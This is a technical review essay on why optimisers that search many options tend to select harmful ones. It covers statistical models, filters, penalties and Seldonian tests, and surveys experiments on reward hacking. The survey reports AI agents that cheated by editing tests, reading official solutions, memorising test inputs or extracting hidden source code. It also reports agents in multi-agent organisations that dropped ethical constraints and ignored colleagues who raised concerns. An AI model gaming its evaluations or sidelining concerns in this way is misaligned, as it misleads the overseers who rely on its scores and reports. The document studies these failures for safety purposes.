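η̂ = p̂ / [(1 − p̂)Υ + p̂]

Υ is the odds ratio for the winner, but p̂ describes the whole top k, and the two groups can differ greatly in composition.

In the Gaussian case with γ = 0.2, p̂ is 20% and the winner's odds ratio is 10.6, so the formula gives a base rate of 2.3% when the true rate is 10%. If bad options have both advantages, it gives 1.1%. For t₄ scores with a mean advantage of 0.5, the formula overestimates the base rate, giving 13%, because the top 200 contain a higher share of bad options than the winners do.

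The formula works if Υ is replaced by the ratio of the two tails at the cutoff, that is, the share of bad options above it divided by the share of good ones. In the first example this ratio is about 2.25, and the estimate is 10%, as it should be. (The check and the correction follow from the model, not from the paper.)

But an auditor can calculate the ratio of the tails only after estimating Δ and γ. To estimate them, Beale and colleagues recommend inspecting a second, well-chosen subset of the options. If the auditor picks this subset at random, the share of bad options in it already estimates η, so the formula is unnecessary.

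Both approaches assume the labels are right. If the base rate is 1% and the lawyer wrongly flags 2% of good rules, about 3% of a random sample will be labelled bad, three times the true share. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* warns against placing "much faith in the precision of such estimates".

### How many clean inspections are enough?

An owner who only wants to show that the risk is low can inspect n options picked at random. If all of them are good, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that η, the base rate of bad options, is below about 3/n. The chance of n clean inspections is (1 − η)^n, which is about e⁻³, or 5%, when η is 3/n, and smaller when η is higher. After 300 clean inspections, for example, the upper limit for η is about 1%.

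Inspection takes a lot of work when the owner has to rely on the worst-case bound. For a search that keeps the best of 100 options, the bound is p ≤ 100η. To guarantee that p is at most 1%, η must be at most one in 10,000, which requires about 30,000 clean inspections. At an hour each, that is more than 15 years of full-time work. If one of the inspected options is bad, the upper limit on η rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the owner needs about 47,000 inspections.

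The insurer can reduce the lawyer's work by testing the search instead of the options. It runs its best-of-100 search 300 times with fresh options, so the computer scores 30,000 options but the lawyer inspects only the 300 winners. If all 300 are good, the rule of three puts p, the chance that the search selects a bad option, below 1%. This bound doesn't depend on assumptions about the base rate, the scoring advantage or the tails.

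The results of trial runs apply only to searches of about the same size. If all the runs score their options on the same historical data, the results are further limited to searches that use those data.

### Subtracting an estimated penalty

The principle does not apply to an objective that "allows sufficiently" for the risk. Subtracting an estimate of the hidden harm from each score is the obvious way to allow for it, but this may be insufficient even if the estimate is right on average, because its errors also affect which option is chosen.

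Suppose every bad rule has a hidden cost of 0.5 standard deviations, so that Δ = 0.5 and γ = 0. The insurer knows which practices could lead to a penalty but not how large the penalty would be. It subtracts its estimate of the penalty from each bad rule's score and nothing from the good rules' scores. The estimates are right on average, with Gaussian errors that have a standard deviation of 0.66.

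The subtraction removes the mean advantage. But the bad scores now contain the errors, which make them 20% more spread out (γ = 0.2). With 10,000 rules and a base rate of 10%, p rises from 41% to 54%. The insurer would have picked fewer bad rules if it had subtracted nothing. The effect depends strongly on the size of the errors:

| Standard deviation of the errors | p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 17% |
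| 0.66 | 54% |
| 1 | 92% |

(These figures come from the exact integral. If estimates for good rules had errors of the same size, p would be 10% in every row, but the errors would make the whole ranking less reliable.)

The bad rules that win tend to be those whose penalties the insurer has underestimated, which is a winner's curse in the penalty estimates. With errors of 0.66, when a bad rule wins with an adjusted score of 4, about 1.2 of that score comes from the underestimate.

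One remedy is to move the estimates towards their average. If all the penalties are equal, the insurer should ignore the individual estimates and subtract 0.5 from every bad rule. If the true penalties vary as much as the errors, it should move each estimate halfway to the average. For Gaussian penalties and errors with a standard deviation of 0.66, this reduces p from 54% to 29%.

Another remedy is to be deliberately pessimistic and subtract more than the estimated penalty. With errors of 0.66, adding a margin of one standard deviation of the errors brings p down to 12%, close to the base rate. A margin of 1.645 standard deviations, which makes the penalty too low only 5% of the time, brings p down to 3%. But a fixed margin becomes inadequate as the search grows, because it doesn't reduce the extra spread. In a search of a billion rules, the same margin leaves p at about 16%. No margin helps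 with a rule whose risk the insurer hasn't recognised, because its estimated penalty is zero.

When the harm and the objective have different units, someone must also decide how heavily to weight the penalty. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), illustrate the difficulty with artificial data on 1,000 job applicants in two groups. They fitted a straight line to predict each applicant's ability from CV quality. On a scale from −3 to 3, the line favoured one group over the other by 0.67 on average, although it didn't use group membership and the groups were equal in size.

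They then added a penalty for this gap. The penalty needed a weight of about 4.9 to bring the gap below 0.1, and they could find that weight only by generating a thousand training sets and trying many weights. An ordinary user has only one data set, so can't do this. Even with a heavy penalty, a method trained on a small data set can find a line that has no gap in that data but a large gap among new applicants.

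### Filters and human reviewers

Before the optimiser chooses, a filter removes the options it flags as bad. In an example with 10,000 rules, Gaussian scores and a base rate of 10%, where bad rules have both advantages (Δ = 0.5, γ = 0.2), p is 87% without a filter. A filter that catches 99% of bad rules and lets every good one through leaves about 10 bad rules among 9,000 good ones, a share of 0.1%.

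With 10 bad rules and 9,000 good ones left, the exact integral gives a p of 3.4%, down from 87%. This is higher than the 0.1% share of bad rules among those left because the surviving bad rules keep their scoring advantage. In a search of a million rules, 1,000 bad ones get past the same filter, and p rises to about 17%.

The filter's overall success rate can also be misleading, because only the highest-scoring bad rules can win, and they are a small part of the bad group. If the filter catches 90% of those and slightly more than 99% of the rest, its overall rate can still be 99%, but p is about 28%. A developer should therefore test a filter on high-scoring bad options, such as those found at the top of the ranking.

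Human review of the finalists works the same way but requires far fewer inspections. The reviewer starts with the highest-scoring rule, rejects it if it is bad, and moves down the list until one passes. In the example with p at 87%, three or four bad rules rank above the best good one on average. A reviewer who made no mistakes would therefore read only four or five rules on average and always end with a good one.

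A reviewer who misses one bad rule in ten leaves p at 28%, as does the filter that misses a tenth of the top-scoring bad rules. If this reviewer checks the finalists after a filter that catches 99% of those bad rules, p falls to about 0.35%, provided that the two make their mistakes independently. They may not, because a pricing rule that discriminates through an obscure combination of postcode and car model could get past both.

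### Examining fewer options

The owner can also reduce p by searching less. In the same example, examining 100 rules instead of 10,000 cuts p from 87% to 43%.

However, shrinking the search can cost the owner more than it saves. Suppose the advantages of bad rules come from hidden costs that average 0.5, have a standard deviation of 0.66 and are independent of net value. After penalties, the rule picked from 10,000 is worth about 2.9 standard deviations more than an average rule, while the rule picked from 100 is worth only about 2.2 more. If the search of 10,000 excluded every bad rule, its pick would be worth 3.8 more. An insurer that cares only about money would therefore rather pay for a filter than shrink its search, unless the penalties have a heavy tail. A regulator who wants fewer people harmed might prefer the smaller search.

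### Releasing only what passes a test

Beale and colleagues suggest that systems searching very large spaces may have to reject unethical outcomes explicitly as part of learning, and they cite Thomas and colleagues' work as an example. The method doesn't require knowing the base rate or how bad options score. The user defines a measure of harm, g, which is above zero when the harm is unacceptable, and chooses a tolerated failure rate δ (delta). The algorithm must then satisfy

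Pr(g(returned solution) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability refers to the random data the algorithm learns from. If δ is 5% and many users run the algorithm on separate data sets, at most about 5% of them should receive a harmful solution. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

Their regression algorithm has three steps:

1. **Split the data.** It puts 20% of the data in one set and 80% in another.
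2. **Choose one candidate.** Using only the smaller set, it looks for a solution that performs well and seems likely to pass the coming test. It requires a wider safety margin here than in the test itself, because a solution that looks barely acceptable on one set often fails on the other.
3. **Test the candidate.** Using the larger set, it calculates an upper confidence limit for the harm. If the limit is acceptable, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

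For example, suppose an insurer considers a pricing rule unacceptable if it overcharges a certain group by more than £5 on average. Among 1,600 held-out customers from that group, a candidate rule overcharges by £3 on average, with a standard deviation of £60. The average has a standard error of £1.50, so its 95% upper limit is 3 + 1.645 × 1.50, or about £5.50, and the rule fails. With 6,400 customers and the same average and standard deviation, the limit would be about £4.20 and the rule would pass. If a rule fails, the insurer can keep last year's tariff. The method may not be usable where there is no existing solution to fall back on.

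The guarantee doesn't depend on how the candidate was found. The only condition, stated in UMass Amherst's tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, is that the search must not use the test data. So an optimiser that strongly favours bad options will fail the test more often, but it cannot push the rate of harmful releases above δ.

In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* reports a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. Thomas and colleagues' algorithms kept the gap within the chosen limit of 0.05 and never returned "No Solution Found".

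A second experiment compares a test with a penalty more directly. In a detailed simulation of a patient with type 1 diabetes, a learning algorithm adjusted the rule for calculating insulin doses. The standard version penalised low blood sugar in its objective, yet often proposed rules that made it more common. The Seldonian version never did so in 200 trials and could improve on the original rule with one to five months of data.

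Both experiments involve harm that can be measured in the data. An insurer can measure price differences, but not a fine that no regulator has imposed yet. To use the method, the insurer has to substitute something observable that it expects to lead to penalties. Thomas and colleagues don't claim to prevent harm that the user never considered. The guarantee also depends on future cases resembling the data.

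It also limits the share of *runs* that end in a harmful release, not the share of *released solutions* that are harmful. Suppose the optimiser's candidate is bad 87% of the time, and the test passes 5% of bad candidates and 80% of good ones. Out of 100 runs, about four release a bad solution and ten release a good one. The guarantee still holds, but roughly 30% of the released solutions are bad. An owner can lower this figure by choosing a smaller δ or by giving the test better candidates, so filters and penalties applied before the test are still useful.

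### What repeated testing does to the guarantee

The guarantee covers one test of one candidate. If an algorithm tests two candidates on the same data and returns one that passes, the overall error rate can reach 2δ, because each test can wrongly pass a harmful candidate with probability δ (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*). For a larger set, the error rate can reach δ times the number of candidates, up to 100%.

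Testing every option filters out many bad ones but no longer guarantees the intended limit on risk. Suppose the insurer applies a 5% test to all 10,000 rules in the earlier example and picks the highest-scoring rule that passes. If each bad rule has a 5% chance of passing regardless of its score, about 50 of the 1,000 bad rules will pass. Even if every good rule passes, p is about 16%, more than three times the intended limit.

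The insurer can restore the guarantee by dividing δ among the candidates. For 10,000 candidates, each test must have a failure rate of at most 0.0005%. With Gaussian errors, this raises the safety margin from 1.645 standard errors to 4.42, so the insurer needs about seven times as much data to keep the same margin in pounds. Collecting that much data may be feasible, but the method works only if the insurer fixes the list of candidates before looking at the test data.

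Revising a candidate after it fails makes the risk harder to control. If an analyst sees the result, changes the rule and tests it again on the same data, the test data have influenced the search, which breaks the condition for the guarantee. Using fresh data for every attempt fixes this, but repeated attempts still raise the chance that a bad candidate passes. If each new candidate is just bad enough to pass 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 14 passes is 51%. Thomas and colleagues give a general upper limit on this chance of kδ for k runs, or 100% if that is smaller.

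One way to control the total is to set a budget in advance. The first test could have a δ of 2.5%, the second 1.25%, the third 0.625% and so on, so that the sum never exceeds 5%, however many tests there are. Later attempts need much stronger evidence. Thomas and colleagues suggest that confidence sequences, limits that stay valid however often someone checks them, might allow a more efficient version.

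Splitting the data causes problems even when the insurer tests only once. A small selection set makes the choice of candidate erratic, and a small test set causes many good candidates to fail. *SNPL* (2025) describes these problems and proposes a method that uses all the data for both selection and testing. It relies on algorithmic stability, which means that changing a few data points hardly changes the choice. Reusing the data to test a stable choice introduces little bias, and the method can account for that bias. *SNPL* applies the method to the personalised delivery of text messages.

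## What do experiments with AI systems show?

Comparing more candidates can make an AI system choose worse ones, but in some experiments it made no difference or helped. Most of the experiments measure the average quality of the chosen option, not the chance p that it is bad. Evidence that bad options score better comes mainly from tests where researchers built in a conflict between the score and good behaviour.

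### Average quality as the search grows

Many experiments use two reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. A "gold" model stands in for human judgement, and a smaller proxy model learns to imitate it from examples. The system picks the answer with the highest proxy score, and researchers then check its gold score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers. As the number of answers N grew, the gold score of the pick first rose and then fell. They describe the curve with the formula

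gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this formula after seeing searches of up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on searches of up to 60,000.

The formula implies that the harm from searching too much builds up slowly. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For best-of-N, the divergence is about ln N − 1, so if quality peaks at 1,000 answers, the search has to reach about 50 billion before its pick is no better than a random answer.

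Proxies trained on more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their own formula accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. It fits both best-of-N and a method that shifts the model's probabilities directly.

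In one of two experiments in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) had a small language model write 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. This setup guaranteed that true reward would fall once the search was large enough, and it did. If the flawed region is the top 5%, the highest-scoring of 14 answers falls in it about half the time, and the highest-scoring of 50 does so 92% of the time.

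The other experiment by Khalaf and colleagues is more informative because the proxies' errors arose from training. They trained proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and used them to select from 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell as selection became stronger. They also discuss proxies that conflict with the true reward from the start, in which case it is best not to select at all.

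They also state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. The theorem needs a further condition, because the average can change direction twice. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then picks a good answer 40% of the time for N = 1, 61% for N = 3, 5% for N = 50 and 63% for N = 1,000. A developer who sees quality start to fall can't assume that it will keep falling, or that a later rise will last.

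These gold scores don't classify answers as good or bad, so p can't be calculated from them. Results on mathematics problems come closer to giving p, because each answer is right or wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy under standard best-of-N rises and then falls as N increases. If "bad" means "wrong", p falls and then rises. Under a more pessimistic selection rule, accuracy kept improving with N.

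### Robots that break safety rules

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) count broken rules directly. They used π0.5, a model that controls a robot, in a simulated environment. At each step the model proposed N short sequences of movements. A scoring program simulated each sequence and picked the one with the highest score. The score gave equal weight to task progress and to safety, such as not touching an obstacle or a simulated human hand.

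The researchers then made the scoring program less accurate. They added errors of about 10 cm to the objects' positions, or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. They ran 60 tasks ten times in each condition:

| Scoring program | N | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| none needed | 1 | 10.3% | 43.8% |
| accurate | 75 | 4.5% | 49.8% |
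| arm too weak | 75 | 7.8% | 48.7% |
| arm too strong | 75 | 9.5% | 47.8% |
| wrong positions | 75 | 9.8% | 44.5% |

Choosing among 75 candidates did not make violations more common overall, even with inaccurate scoring. (With 600 runs per row, only the drop to 4.5% is clearly larger than chance would produce.)

But this optimiser was not blind to harm, because its score already included a penalty for every violation that the program predicted. The hidden cost came only from violations that the program missed, and these did become more common. For 40 of the tasks, Khattar and colleagues took saved sets of 75 candidates and applied a stricter rule, which discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and picked the best of the rest. With wrong positions, this rule picked an unsafe movement 95 times when it could choose among the first five candidates, and 161 times when it could choose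 among all 75. (The figure for five candidates leaves out 268 decisions where no candidate looked safe. Those decisions return in the figure for 75 and may explain part of the rise.)

As N grew, missed violations under the ordinary score rose from 17 to 50 for one error in the arm's response and from 16 to 42 for the other. This fits the model's account of what happens when a program allows for only part of the harm. Subtracting the harm that the program detects reduces bad picks overall, but a larger search finds more candidates whose harm the program doesn't detect.

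Total violations also rose in some groups of tasks, in one group from 5 of 50 runs at N = 30 to 9 of 50 at N = 75. But Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, and a difference of this size could easily be chance.

Violations fell when the system chose among candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, instead of always taking the top one. At the best settings tested, the violation rate dropped from 7.8% to 5.2% when the simulated arm was too weak, and from 9.5% to 7.2% when it was too strong.

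### Agents that search for working code

Selecting among more options doesn't always lead to more cheating. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents four times on each of 89 tasks in a computer terminal. At every turn, one model proposed four or eight actions and a more capable model picked one. The agents solved more tasks with this selection than without it.

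The researchers then had another AI model look for cheating, such as editing the tests or copying the published solution, in all 2,300 successful runs:

| Actions compared per turn | Successful runs | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 4 (0.9%) |
| 4 | 931 | 9 (1.0%) |
| 8 | 939 | 4 (0.4%) |

This is evidence against a large effect, but not against a modest one. In the Gaussian model with an advantage of half a standard deviation, choosing among eight options multiplies the odds of a bad pick by only about 1.8. With so few cases of cheating, a standard exact test can't rule out a 2.5-fold rise between the first row and the last. The selecting model also had instructions to look for genuine progress, so it was not simply maximising a test score.

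In one of the 17 cases, selection did lead to a bad choice. The task was ambiguous, and the selecting model picked an attempt to reach the benchmark's online repository. It then kept picking actions that downloaded the repository and read the official solution.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied longer searches, in which coding agents repeatedly revise their programs. Each of 30 tasks had visible tests of individual features and hidden tests of the features in combination. They measured cheating by the gap between the two pass rates. More search steps did not reliably close the gap, and in the worst tenth of cases it often widened.

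The gap is an imperfect measure of cheating, because code that is merely poorly designed can also pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones. In an extreme case of cheating, one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Most programs had nearly perfect visible scores by the end, so the score could no longer distinguish good programs from bad ones. The choice among tied programs then depends on the search method and on how many of them are bad.

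A search that learns from its results can even reduce cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a process that rewrites agents and selects them by a numeric grade. On 38 test cases from a different kind of task, later agents in the sequence cheated less than earlier ones. In the model, cheating would fall if it lowered the grade on the tasks used for selection, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

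### Do bad options score better?

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a large effect of cheating on the measured ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol sometimes exploited flaws in the tests. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts:

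| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, but they show that a model can score far higher when its cheating goes undetected.

METR's evaluation didn't measure Δ, the average scoring advantage of bad options. That would require comparing the scores of cheating and honest attempts at the same tasks, because if Sol could have solved a task honestly, cheating gained it nothing. The evaluation also didn't vary the number of attempts an optimiser could choose from.

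In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single AI agents and to "organisations" of several agents with different roles, and measured business results and ethics separately. In ten tasks, the agents wrote business proposals for scenarios based on American enforcement cases, such as one in which a bank wants higher profits. AI judges scored the proposals for business value and for adherence to the principles used to train the models. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which patients to treat for sepsis.

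With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, organisations did better on business and worse on ethics. With the later Opus 4.5, the difference nearly disappeared in two of the three settings. The table shows the organisations' average score minus the single agents', on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
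| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused more often, which gave them perfect ethics scores and low business scores. But for Opus 4.1, refusals explain only about 22% of the ethics gap on proposals. Human raters, who didn't know which system had written a proposal, also rated the organisations' proposals as less ethical, by 0.38 to 0.72. Shen and colleagues did not find the same gap in OpenAI's GPT models.

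These results fit the idea that bad options score better, but the researchers chose tasks where that would be true. In the news task, they drew each article's views from a lognormal distribution, with a higher mean for misinformation. In the sepsis task, treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The business scenarios are based on conduct that regulators had already penalised, so, like the bribery cases, they involve bad options that somebody had found attractive. The results don't show how often a randomly chosen bad option would outscore a good one.

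The comparison also doesn't test whether p grows with the number of options. Organisations tried a wider variety of approaches and found the most profitable and least ethical solutions, as a larger search might, but Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to how the agents divided the work. Agents with narrow assignments dropped ethical constraints, and some stopped emailing colleagues who raised concerns. One agent working alone could search just as widely without these failures.

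*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and measured how often seven agents cheated. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. All but two of the agents cheated more than half the time. This shows that agents often make a bad choice when one is available, but it is not evidence that optimising over more options makes a bad choice more likely. To test that, the researchers would have to vary the number of candidate solutions and check whether the selected one was a cheat more often. The same limitation applies to any test in which an agent misbehaves under pressure to earn money.

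### Can small samples predict rare behaviour?

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory to predict harmful answers that are too rare to appear in an ordinary test. Their method relies on the fact that a query may have a tiny but measurable chance of producing a harmful answer, even if the model refuses every time someone tries it. The forecast has four steps:

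1. Calculate this probability, P, for each of several hundred test queries.
2. Convert each P to −ln(−ln P), which spreads out the small values.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest results, plotted against the logarithm of how rare each is among the queries.
4. Extend the line to the rarest query expected in real use.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a P of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a P of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in queries. The line therefore predicts a P of about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

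Jones and colleagues tested this on four versions of Anthropic's Claude, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but its average error was a factor of about 50. A method that fitted a lognormal distribution to −ln P for all the queries had an average error of a factor of about 250. The first forecast was too low 34% of the time, and the lognormal forecast was too low 72% of the time.

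They also forecast whether a particular harmful answer would appear at least once in up to 500,000 uses. Forecasts based on 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The chance that a harmful output appears at least once in many uses is different from the chance that an optimiser picks one. If one output in 10,000 is harmful and people use 10,000 outputs, the chance that at least one is harmful is 63%. An optimiser that examines 10,000 outputs uses only one of them, and in the earlier Gaussian example with this base rate, that output was bad about 0.06% of the time. The scores of harmful outputs affect how often the optimiser picks one, but they don't affect the 63% chance that one appears when people use all 10,000.

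Jones and colleagues also considered an attacker who seeks the single most effective query. This attacker is optimising, but ranks queries by the harm itself. An insurer's system ranks rules by profit, so predicting which rule it will choose requires the scores of both good and bad rules. Their method could still help estimate the base rate of a rare behaviour.

All the forecasts assume that queries in real use come from the same distribution as the test queries. That assumption would fail if attackers changed their approach after a refusal, or if a search built on its own best results.

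### Has anyone measured all the quantities together?

None of these studies reports the base rate η, the mean advantage Δ, the extra spread γ and the chance of a bad pick p for the same system, but two of them produced enough data to calculate all four.

For the robot with wrong object positions, Khattar and colleagues recorded a score for each of the 75 candidates at about 20,000 decisions, and checked every candidate in the accurate simulation. The share of unsafe candidates gives η, and comparing the scores of unsafe and safe candidates gives Δ and γ. The scores should be compared separately for each decision, because pooling all the decisions could understate Δ, as pooling scores from different winters did for the insurer.

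Khalaf and colleagues' second experiment allows a much larger search, with 12,600 answers per prompt, each given a proxy score and a gold score. One could call the worst 1% of answers to each prompt bad (η = 1%) and count how often the proxy picks one. If bad answers had no scoring advantage, about 8 of the 800 picks would be bad. With Gaussian scores and an advantage of half a standard deviation, the model predicts about 47. If the worst answers also get low proxy scores, the number would be below 8, and searching more would make the system safer.
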